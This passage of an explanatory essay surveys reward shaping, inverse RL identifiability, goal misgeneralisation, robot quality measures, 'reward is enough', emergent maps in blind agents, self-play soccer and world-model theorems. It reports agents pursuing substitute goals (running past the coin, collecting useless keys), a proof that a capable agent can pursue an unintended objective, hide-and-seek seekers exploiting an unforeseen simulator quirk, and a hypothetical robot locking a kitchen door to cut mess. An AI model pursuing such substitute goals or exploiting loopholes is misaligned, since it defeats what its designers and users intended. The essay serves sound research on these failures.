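Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero if the attempt ends at sₙ, and it shrinks to zero if the attempt goes on forever. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

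For the arm, let Φ be minus the distance from the tip to the point, and let γ be 0.99. When the arm is straight, its tip is at (3, 0), which is 1 away from the point. A step that reduces the distance to 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.109. Standing still earns 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of 1 if it continues forever. An arm that reaches the point collects bonuses with the same discounted total, plus the original reward for touching it. The bonuses therefore don't change the advantage of reaching the point over standing still.

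The proof concerns the best policies, and training usually stops before it finds one. The distance bonus gives the arm useful feedback from its first step, which eases the problem of sparse reward. It can also affect which of several equally good policies the arm learns. Suppose the engineer adds a second potential that is higher when the elbow is on the side away from the vase. The arm gains a bonus for moving its elbow there and loses it when the attempt ends. The tied postures remain tied, but a learner that cannot yet predict the loss responds to the gain and may settle on the safer side. A poorly chosen potential can mislead the learner in the same way, for example by drawing the tip straight towards a point behind an obstacle.

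### Many rewards behind one behaviour

Since shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, someone who watches an expert cannot tell whether the expert's reward included the shaping bonus. This limits *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations. Economists and statisticians call a quantity *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data would narrow it down but not determine it. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much about the reward remains undetermined for several kinds of data.

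They first consider a perfect expert who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An observer can learn which actions are optimal in each state, but nothing about how much worse the others are. More precisely, a different reward R₂ fits the same behaviour if there is some function Ψ, giving a number for each state, such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal. Here E means the average over what might happen next. The function Ψ can be anything, and so can the size of the gap for each suboptimal action. If an expert always avoids the vase, the observer can infer that hitting it is worse, but the penalty could be tiny or enormous. An expert who always uses the same posture reveals even less, because the observer cannot tell whether the other postures are worse or equally good.

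An imperfect expert can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. In one common model, the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is zero for the best action and more negative for worse ones, and β measures how reliably the expert avoids serious mistakes. If β is known, we can infer how much reward each mistake loses from how often the expert makes it. This determines the reward except for potential-based shaping and changes that shift reward between an action's possible outcomes without affecting its average. But this holds only if the expert's mistakes follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations rarely do.

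This ambiguity does not matter if a robot only needs an optimal policy for the environment in which the expert worked, but it can matter a great deal in other environments. Suppose a mug placed on a narrow shelf falls off half of the time. A reward of +10 when it stays and −10 when it falls averages 0, so a reward of 0 in both cases fits the data equally well. On a wider shelf, where the mug falls only 10% of the time, the first reward averages 8 and the second still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any action whose results have changed, the average reward that an algorithm has inferred could be any number. The result requires a reward that depends on the next state, as this one does. It applies when engineers infer a reward in simulation and use it on a real robot. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the problem.

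### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Langosco and colleagues point out that a similar ambiguity affects a policy trained on a known reward. They found cases of what they call *goal misgeneralisation*, including their CoinRun agent, which kept its skill but ran past the coin.

In one maze game, an agent trained to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training helped only partly, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained with twice as many chests as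 keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them took time.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that such failures require two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire a robust skill, and some substitute goal must correlate with the reward during training but not afterwards. They expect the agent to pursue the substitute when it is easier to learn or provides more frequent feedback.

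*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two objectives that have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. In some other situation, however, every policy that is optimal for the second objective does very badly on the first. Training on the first objective can then produce a fully capable agent that pursues the second. The paper proves that this failure is possible but does not show how likely it is.

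Training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal even when the reward slightly favors the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which a few levels distinguish the two goals. If returns range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the goals, a policy that pursues the wrong one loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can end with that policy. In the paper's grid games, ordinary training produced policies that pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals in two games, and about 1% in the third. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels largely fixed CoinRun, but that percentage is not enough in every game.

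Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the return it gets. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so a program that searches for high regret will find those levels and repeat them. In theory, an agent that keeps its worst-case regret low cannot misgeneralise within the range of levels considered. In practice, the methods they tested usually did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The most flexible method was robust even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished the goals, provided it could calculate the best possible return exactly. When it had to estimate that return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on the game with keys and chests.

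Regret-based training also requires a simulator that can produce the relevant situations and a reward that is correct in them. It could teach the three-link arm to avoid the vase only if the simulator can put a vase beside the arm and the reward penalizes hitting it.

Later work has made it easier to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most agents were trained on one object and then on another. Each agent was then offered pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. For about 90% of the held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often, although training did not require its preferences to be this consistent. Preferences from the first stage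 often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the resulting preferences.

These agents generally favoured shape over colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues had followed colour. This suggests that which feature an agent favours depends on the details of its training. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents are small and their mazes deliberately simple, so it is unclear how well such a model would work for a robot.

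Another approach is to use policies that people can read, such as the decision trees described in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026). In a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner, inspecting the tree showed that the policy had misgeneralised. Neural networks behaved the same way, but their weights did not provide a comparable set of rules to check.

### Measuring how a robot does a task

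A policy that pursues the wrong goal eventually loses reward, but two policies that reach the same goal in different ways may earn the same reward, so evaluators need other measures to tell them apart. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers rely too heavily on the success rate and often do not define success. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then knock the cup over while putting it down. Two considered the attempt a failure and one considered it a success.

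They recommend writing the criteria in advance, recording which sub-goals the robot reaches, and describing its failures. In one of their tests, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. They succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts, too close to say which was better. When the first policy failed, it had usually missed or dropped the bar. The second picked the bar up every time but sometimes took it to the wrong place. In a pancake task, a policy that succeeded in only four of 23 attempts had flipped the pancake every time but had trouble picking it up afterwards.

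Successful attempts can also differ. One policy for pushing a bowl took 4 seconds in its smoothest attempt and 15 seconds in its least smooth, in which the arm moved back and forth above the bowl before touching it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measured smoothness with *spectral arc length*, which breaks the hand's speed over time into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve. Jerkier movement produces a longer curve and a more negative score. The smoothest attempt scored −2.72 and the least smooth −11.13.

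Another common measure is *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) calculates it from four successive joint positions q, separated by a time Δt:

jₜ = (qₜ₊₃ − 3qₜ₊₂ + 3qₜ₊₁ − qₜ) / Δt³

It also reports a "safe rate", the share of attempts in which the robot never hits the table with a force above 20 newtons. Like a reward, this measure covers only what somebody thought to include, so an arm could knock over a vase and still count as safe.

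Tests of VLA policies have begun to include such measures. *RoboEval* (2025) compares the VLA policy π0.5 with ACT, another policy that learns by imitation. In a box-packing task, π0.5 succeeded 54% of the time and ACT 48%, a difference within the margin of error. But ACT's hand travelled 1.7 metres on average, while π0.5's travelled 4.6 metres with four times as much jerk. Yang and colleagues also record events such as grasping the wrong object. In one attempt counted as a success, the robot had mistakenly put an orange in the bin along the way. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) finds that changing a VLA policy's inputs can substantially alter how the robot moves in successful attempts, even when the success rate holds up. A stable success rate is therefore weak evidence that the robot will keep moving as its owner has seen it move.

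Success and quality are related, however. In four simulated tasks, *Prism-GRPO* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts in the same scene. In at least 89.5% of scenes, the successful attempts had gentler unintended collisions on average. Training a robot only for success may therefore also make it somewhat gentler. But this comparison doesn't show how much the successful attempts differ from one another.

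No single measure captures quality for every task. *Shades of Success* (2026) compares several measures with human ratings. Among successful attempts at closing a drawer, raters preferred smoother movements. For stacking cubes, path length matched their judgement best. For inserting a peg into a hole, the attempts they liked best tended to be longer and jerkier, because those attempts lined up the peg precisely. Adding a general penalty for jerk to the reward could therefore improve the drawer policy but make the peg policy worse.

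## Competences that training produces and no reward names

An engineer can write a penalty for jerky movement into the reward, but robots and simulated agents also learn abilities that no reward term describes, such as remembering where a wall stood. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue more generally that perception, memory, planning, language and social skill can all arise because they help an agent maximise one simple reward, without a separate objective for each.

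"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. To score well, the robot would have to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them, remember where they are, predict messes from conversation, and encourage young children to make less mess. Even an agent with a simpler reward, only a point for every round pebble it collects, might have to find pebble beaches, learn how the tides move the stones, and persuade people to help.

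### From a simple reward to many abilities

The argument has three steps:

- In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn a high return, even from a simple reward.
- An agent that maximises the return therefore has those abilities.
- A powerful learning algorithm with enough experience will come close to maximising the return.

The second step follows from the first almost by definition, so the thesis depends on the other two.

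Whether an agent needs an ability depends on its environment as well as its reward. A score of v *requires* an ability if every policy that scores at least v has it. In the mug example, suppose that some mugs are wet and slip however the arm grips them. If mugs slip in 2% of attempts, an arm that never recovers can still score 0.98, so a score of 0.97 does not require recovery. If they slip in 30% of attempts and the reward stays the same, an arm that scores at least 0.97 fails at most three times in 100, so it must recover from at least 27 of every 30 slips.

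A robot also doesn't need a particular ability to achieve a score if it can achieve that score another way. The kitchen robot could reduce mess by encouraging the children to make less of it, or by locking the kitchen door. Silver and colleagues rely on the richness of the environment to make the abilities they list necessary, so the need for those abilities comes largely from the environment rather than the reward. In the pebble example, the tides and the helpful people are features of the beach that aren't included in the rule about pebbles. A theorem discussed in the next section gives conditions under which a policy must contain a predictive model of its surroundings to succeed at many goals.

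Silver and colleagues present the third step as a conjecture and give no guarantee of how much experience a learner would need. The step can fail when reward is sparse, even if a high score would require many abilities.

### A map in the memory of a blind agent

Engineers have long given robots explicit mapping software for navigating buildings. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained a simulated agent without such software and looked for a map in its memory. The agent moves through virtual replicas of real houses. At the start of each attempt, it receives the coordinates of a goal, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of where it stands. It can go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

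The agent has no camera or sense of touch, so it gets no direct information about walls. Its inputs are the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and a signal that shows how close the goal is once the agent is within half a metre of it. The position readings contain no errors. The agent uses a common type of recurrent network, which passes a memory of 3,072 numbers from each step to the next. Nothing in the network's design resembles a map.

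For every action except stopping, the reward is

rₜ = d(sₜ) − d(sₜ₊₁) − 0.001

where d is the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal. Stopping at the goal earns 2.5, and stopping anywhere else earns 0. The agent therefore earns reward for getting closer and pays a small fee for each step. Getting halfway pays something even if the agent never arrives, so this is not quite the kind of bonus that leaves the best policies unchanged.

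The reward has no term for remembering, mapping or noticing collisions, but it does depend on a map, because the simulator needs the building's layout to calculate d. When the agent walks into a dead end with the goal just behind the wall, the straight-line distance falls but d rises, and the agent loses reward. During training, the reward therefore carries information about walls that the agent's senses do not provide, but the agent receives no reward during testing.

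The blind agent trained for about two billion steps in 483 buildings. It reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in 18 buildings it had never entered. A comparable agent with a depth camera, trained by other researchers on a larger set of buildings, succeeded in 94.0% of attempts, a difference within the margin of error. The blind agent took longer routes. It scored 62.9% on a measure that multiplies success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken, while the sighted agent scored 83.0%.

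Without memory, the blind agent reached almost no goals. Wijmans and colleagues limited the network to its most recent observations, then increased how many it could use. Performance kept improving up to about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89 metres on average. Suddenly limiting a trained network's memory could exaggerate the effect, because the network never trained under those conditions. But agents trained from the start with a 256-step memory also did worse than the agent with unlimited memory.

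The agent spends most of its time near walls, although its reward favours fast, direct travel. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that a blind agent in an unknown house can find obstacles only by bumping into them. It can infer a collision when it tries to move forward 25 centimetres and its position does not change to match. To find out whether the network had learned this, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations. The probe could tell with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only ten of the 3,072 activations, it was still 96% accurate.

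A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether an agent uses its memory, Wijmans and colleagues waited until the first agent had reached a goal, then copied its memory into a second blind agent and had that agent travel from the same starting point to the same goal. They had trained the second agent to start with such memories, but in other buildings. It scored 85.0% for efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

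Part of that gain arose because the second agent attempted only the routes on which the first had succeeded. The researchers therefore also trained second agents that began with an empty memory, and others that received the memory of an untrained network that had travelled the same route. Second agents given the first agent's memory beat both groups by 13 points, which is a fairer estimate of the memory's benefit. The memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so it was more than a list of moves to repeat.

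The second agent improved on the first one's route mainly by leaving out detours. The researchers marked detours by hand in 216 attempts and found at least one in 62% of them, averaging 101 steps. Reconstructing the first agent's past positions from its memory worked less well for positions on a detour, so the memory had apparently kept mostly what was useful for reaching the goal. Where the first agent's route was inefficient, the second also cut corners. Its path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the earlier one, or 0.55 metres on the way back. An agent with an empty memory would stray from the path too, so these distances are weaker evidence of a map than the 13 points.

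In another test, the researchers trained a separate network to use the agent's memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of where the agent had been. They scored each plan by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true free space by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory. The plans are rough, and the drawing network had also learned what houses usually look like. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the drawing network often added a second wall parallel to the first, making a corridor. But it could also use that knowledge when drawing from the untrained network's memory, so the knowledge does not explain the difference in scores.

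A second agent could complete many routes of up to 5 metres with its position sensor switched off, using only the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. Wijmans and colleagues had to give it extra rewards in training, including one for turning towards the shortest path. They do not claim to fully explain how the first agent builds its map. They use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, a weaker meaning than some researchers on animal navigation give it.

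### What the training buildings contributed

The same reward can also produce an agent that cannot navigate a new house. Wijmans and colleagues trained agents of the same design in a single building each, using coordinates fixed to the building instead of to the agent's starting point. These agents learned nearly the shortest routes (99% efficiency) and did not follow walls. They reached the goal in 100% of attempts in their own building and 0% in new ones.

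In one building with fixed coordinates, the agent's position, heading and goal are enough to determine the best next move, so the agent can learn a table of routes without remembering what happened a minute ago. In an unfamiliar building, the agent can't tell from its coordinates where the walls are, so it has to find and remember them. The experiment changed both the number of buildings and the type of coordinates, so it does not show how much each change contributed. It does show that a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward in training without learning to navigate anywhere else.

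The reason is that training maximises an average:

J(π) = average of G(π, e) over situations e drawn from D

Here G(π, e) is the expected return of policy π in situation e, which includes the building, the starting point and the goal, and D is the training distribution. The reward rule enters the formula through G, and the buildings enter through D. Cutting the number of buildings from 483 to one and fixing the coordinates changed the best policy from one that explores to one that memorises, while the reward rule stayed the same. Someone who reads only the rule therefore cannot tell which of these policies training will produce.

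The training distribution was therefore part of the specification. An engineer who wants an agent that can navigate unfamiliar buildings conveys "unfamiliar" by training it in hundreds of different ones. The agent learned what houses are like from detailed scans of real buildings, which contain far more information than the two-line reward rule. The scans also limited what it learned. Wijmans and colleagues say it is unclear how their results would carry over to a drone in a large forest.

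The agent's senses also mattered. When the researchers drew floor plans from the memory of a trained agent with a depth camera, the plans were slightly worse than an untrained network's by one measure and better by another. The sighted agent may keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect, or it may rely on looking. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps arise only when the learner has no easier solution. If they are right, giving an agent more information about a rich environment can mean that it has to develop fewer abilities, which complicates the first step of the "reward is enough" argument.

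Work on robot hands had already shown how much the choice of training situations can matter. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI researchers trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to turn a block to a target orientation. They rewarded it for moving the block towards the target and reaching it, and penalised it for dropping the block. The hand learned to pivot the block between two fingers and to shift its fingers one at a time while the others held on, although nobody had demonstrated or rewarded these moves. A policy trained with varied simulated friction, weights, sizes and other properties typically managed 13 turns in a row on a real hand, while one trained without these variations typically managed none.

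A gap in the training distribution may become visible only when the robot encounters something new. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that could handle almost every surface but tripped on a rough, high-friction carpet. The company's chief technology officer said the team then went back to the office and bought carpets.

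### One objective, after the drills

Engineers can also make the training situations harder automatically. In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, applied self-play to a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward when the seekers could not see any of them, and the seekers earned reward when they could see at least one. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away beforehand. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, the reward depended only on who was visible. But the researchers had given the agents ready-made actions for grabbing and locking objects, which made these discoveries much easier.

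In September 2026, the robotics company Skild AI announced that it had used self-play to teach a humanoid robot soccer. According to its *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the company gave its model S1 the single objective of scoring and had it play simulated matches against recent versions of itself. At first S1 could barely walk. Later it learned to get up after a fall, and eventually to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. Skild AI says that it wrote no rewards for these behaviours and that they emerged because they helped S1 score. After 140 years of simulated play, the company transferred the policy to a real robot and played a match against it.

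The single objective applies only to the last stage of training. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), which draws on the company's published account, reports that S1 first practised kicking, and dribbling at different speeds and in different directions, in drills that each had their own reward and a human reference to follow. Before the drills, S1 had trained on videos of people, recordings from sensor gloves, simulations, and sessions in which people steered robots remotely. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, similarly says that S1 built on existing physical skills and had no human demonstrations "during self-play".

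The drills weaken the claim that one goal was enough. Dribbling is listed among the skills that emerged, but the robot had already practised it with a reward written for that purpose. Self-play may have taught it to dribble past an opponent, a real but smaller addition. The evidence that skills emerged without their own rewards is stronger for shielding and tackling, since neither is among the reported drills. The remark that S1 could barely walk at first is puzzling if it had already completed a dribbling course, unless the 140 years include the drills.

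No outside group appears to have tested the robot. The only public evidence is the company's description and videos, which don't include match results or success rates for particular skills. Humanoids Daily notes that detailed methods are still to come and that the announcement omits the computing budget and the number of parallel matches. To find out what the scoring reward contributed, Skild AI could train one version of S1 without the drills and another without the human data, give each the same 140 years of self-play, and count the tackles, recoveries and goals.

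Skild AI compares its result to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by self-play and beat its predecessor 100 games to 0. But starting from scratch is harder in soccer than in Go. Two untrained humanoids fall over and neither scores, whereas a game of Go between two players who place stones at random still has a winner, so the program can learn from even its first games.

Earlier soccer projects also taught their players basic skills before matches. *Team Players*, a newsletter article, describes simulated footballers that first learned basic movement from 105 minutes of motion capture of real players. They then practised four drills, such as following a point while dribbling, before they played as teams. Researchers at Google DeepMind taught miniature robots individual skills, then combined them through self-play. *Reinforcement learning AI might bring humanoid robots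 to the real world*, in Science News, reports that these robots learned to stand in the way of an opponent's shot. They also walked nearly twice as fast as they did with the manufacturer's controller and got up in less than half the time. This comparison with the controller is better evidence of useful learning than a video of a match, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward for scoring.

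Newer projects still use human movement. In *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the robot first copies human kicks and then learns to adjust to where the ball is, because training everything at once makes the objectives conflict. A study from August 2026 added *motion priors*, which reward the robot for moving in ways that resemble recorded movement. Booster Robotics (2026), which makes the robot used in that study, reports a success rate of about 90% for kicks from near the opponent's goal.

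Supporters of "reward is enough" can reply that a reward for scoring would eventually produce the same play without human data and drills, which only save time. None of these projects rules that out, but they suggest that, with the amount of training researchers can do today, the third step of the argument often requires additional rewards or help from people.

Even if scoring were the only reward throughout, the opponents would still help specify what the robot learns. Shielding the ball is useful only if someone tries to take it, and against a passive opponent the same reward would favour walking straight to the goal. Self-play provides opponents that make shielding worthwhile, but it also limits training to opponents that play like S1. A person might use a trick that no earlier version of S1 tried, and the robot might not cope with it even if it plays well against its own copies.

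### Causing a competence and specifying it

"The reward produced this skill" can mean that the reward caused the skill or that it specified it. A reward *causes* a skill if the trained policy would have lacked it under a different reward, with the rest of training unchanged. A reward *specifies* a skill, in a given training distribution, if every policy that earns as much reward as the trained one has the skill. The causal claim is about one course of training, and researchers can test it by changing the reward and training again. The claim about specification covers all the policies that training could have produced, so it is false if even one of them earns as much reward without the skill.

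There is good evidence that training produced the blind agent's map, because the memories of untrained networks were no better than empty ones in the transplant test. But this comparison removes all the training, not just the reward. A more specific test of the reward's effect would train an agent in the same 483 buildings on another reward, such as one for walking as far as possible, and check whether a map still forms. Detours faded from the original agent's memory, which is indirect evidence that the goal shaped what it stored.

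But the reward did not specify the map. The agents that trained in one building earned nearly the highest possible return under the same reward without needing to map an unfamiliar place as they went. Even in unfamiliar buildings, a high success rate does not require a map. Wijmans and colleagues tested an agent that followed a simple hand-written rule, inspired by insects, of heading straight for the goal and following any wall it hit. With a hint at each wall about whether to turn left or right, it reached every goal, but its efficiency was only 46%, compared with 62.9% for the blind agent. That higher efficiency may require a map, but the experiments do not prove it.

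In soccer, the reward for scoring could have caused S1 to tackle even though that reward does not specify tackling. Another policy might score just as many goals by keeping its distance and waiting for the opponent to lose the ball.

Conversely, a reward can specify a competence that training fails to produce. If a humanoid robot must get up after falls to beat a good opponent, then every policy that scores high enough can get up. But the robot may still fail to learn this if the reward is sparse.

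For an engineer, the difference matters most when something other than the reward changes. Suppose a company retrains a delivery robot with a better camera and the same reward. If the reward merely caused the old robot to remember its surroundings, the new one may rely on its camera instead and get lost when the lights fail. The same reward does not guarantee memory, so the company would have to test for it directly.

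Checking the reward is an equally unreliable way to find abilities that nobody wanted. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to look over the hiders' walls. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this until the seekers did it.

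## What success at many goals proves about a policy's knowledge

The "reward is enough" argument starts from the claim that an agent needs many abilities to succeed in a rich environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for one ability, predicting the results of actions. It shows that any policy that does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough set of multi-step goals determines an approximate model of its environment.

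The proof bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's long-disputed 1991 proposal that an agent can behave intelligently without an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Researchers use the term *world model* for learned simulators, video generators and much else, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. In the theorem, it means a table of estimated probabilities, one for each combination of a state, an action and a possible next state.

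### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns policies that receive a goal as an input, much as a VLA policy receives an instruction. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into a sequence, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a robot that has to clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in the sequence, which is three here. A goal can also include alternative sequences, such as cleaning the two rooms in the other order, and its depth is then the depth of the longest one.

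The *failure rate* δ compares a policy with the best possible one. For every goal of depth n or less, the policy must satisfy

Pr(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible Pr(success))

When δ is 0.1, a robot must succeed at least 90% of the time at a goal the best policy always achieves, but only 36% of the time at one the best policy achieves 40% of the time.

Let p be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that the policy alone determines an estimate p̂ of this probability, with an error of at most

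|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/44.1), or about 0.11, at a depth of 50, and √(0.5/449.1), or about 0.03, at a depth of 500. Raising the failure rate δ to 0.5 at a depth of 500 only raises the bound to about 0.045, so even an agent that does half as well as possible at very long goals must have learned a lot about its environment.

### Reading a probability from a first action

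The proof works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose that an arm is lifting a wet mug, which slips with probability 0.2, and that the arm can always pick the mug up again. An observer who does not know this probability gives the arm a goal with two alternatives:

- press the left button, then lift the mug ten times and have it slip at most k times;
- press the right button, then lift the mug ten times and have it slip more than k times.

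The arm cannot influence how often the mug slips, so the only real decision is which button to press. An optimal policy chooses the likelier alternative:

| k | Chance of at most k slips | Chance of more than k slips | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | right |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | left |

The observer raises k until the arm switches to the left button, which happens at k = 2. Dividing k by the ten lifts gives an estimate of 0.2. This estimate is exactly right only by luck, because ten lifts can give estimates only in tenths.

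An imperfect policy may choose the less likely alternative if its chance is at least 1 − δ times the other's. With δ = 0.1, the arm still has to press the right button at k = 1, because 0.38 is less than 0.9 × 0.62. With δ = 0.5, it could press the left button at k = 1, and the estimate would be 0.1.

The general bound follows from how far the switch can be from the average number of slips. In N lifts, the number of slips has average Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)). If the arm switches at k\*, its choices on either side of the switch imply that the chance of k\* or more slips is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and so is the chance of k\* or fewer. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a result at least t standard deviations above the average has probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the average. So if k\* is t standard deviations from the average, then t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ),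 and k\*/N is within √[p(1 − p)/(N(1 − δ))] of p. The goal has n = 2N + 1 sub-goals, one for the button and two for each lift (the lift itself and its result). Substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound above.

The observer can reconstruct the whole table by repeating this for every state, action and next state. The theorem assumes the agent is competent at all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only about n of them for each probability.

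Those goals are complicated, however. "At most two slips in ten lifts" covers 56 sequences of results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that goals with two alternatives of one sequence each are enough. For example, the observer could have the arm choose between one lift that slips and several lifts in a row that do not. If p is 0.2, seven lifts without a slip have a chance of 0.21 and eight have a chance of 0.17, so an optimal arm switches to the single slip when the run grows from seven lifts to eight. This places p between 0.188 and 0.203. For δ below 0.5, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

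### Tests in a small random world

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the extraction in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 10, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least training and 0.066 for those with the most. With goals of depth 50, the errors were 0.157 and 0.034.

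Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the best-trained agents' error only to 0.031. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts gives a typical error of about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned, not from the extraction.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate on the either-or goals. Its guarantee is weaker, because its bound on the average error is never lower than the average failure rate, however deep the goals are.

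Each agent in the experiment estimated a table of probabilities from its experience and used the table to plan. The extraction algorithm used only the agent's choices, so the experiment shows that these choices can reveal a model the agent already has. It does not test whether agents acquire a world model when nobody builds one in.

### Short-sighted goals and single rewards

Richens and colleagues also prove that a policy can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next step and still not determine any transition probability. Suppose the goal is to be holding the mug at the next step, and gripping the handle works 90% of the time and gripping the rim 80%. An optimal policy grips the handle, but it would do the same if the chances were 30% and 20%. Its choice shows only that the handle is at least as good as the rim. In the either-or goals, the observer can vary the threshold k and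 use such comparisons to measure the probability.

An older result, the *good regulator theorem*, has a similar weakness. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970, and it is famous for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible always responds to the same state in the same way. Even a controller that takes the same action in every state does that.

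Many robots learn from one reward instead of a wide set of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. The calculation assumes that the reward depends on the state, that all possible environments are equally likely beforehand, and that the policy is deterministic and memoryless. A world with 20 states and five actions has 5²⁰ such policies, each equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best gives log₂ 5²⁰, or about 46 bits of information. A full model of that world has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy reveals only a small part of it. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives no guarantee for the mug arm, which has a single goal.

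### Agents that cannot see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removes both assumptions. For policies that choose at random, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would fail half of the time whatever k was, and its choices would reveal nothing about the mug.

The extension to partial observability surprisingly covers even an agent whose observations are always the same. Cifuentes explains that this works because the goals refer to the true state of the world and have no time limit. The agent needs to know the probability only to choose which button to press. After that, it can act at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, perhaps without knowing it. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It does fail if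 the goals refer to what the agent observes, because an agent that always sees the same thing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

Nayebi considers tests of this second kind, in which the agent predicts what it will observe after a given series of actions. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so success at these tests does not generally reveal the transition probabilities. But success does require memory. Suppose two mugs look identical, and the one that just slipped is much more likely to slip again. An agent that predicts well must remember which mug slipped. The result covers only differences that the tests measure, so an agent need not remember anything that never affects its score.

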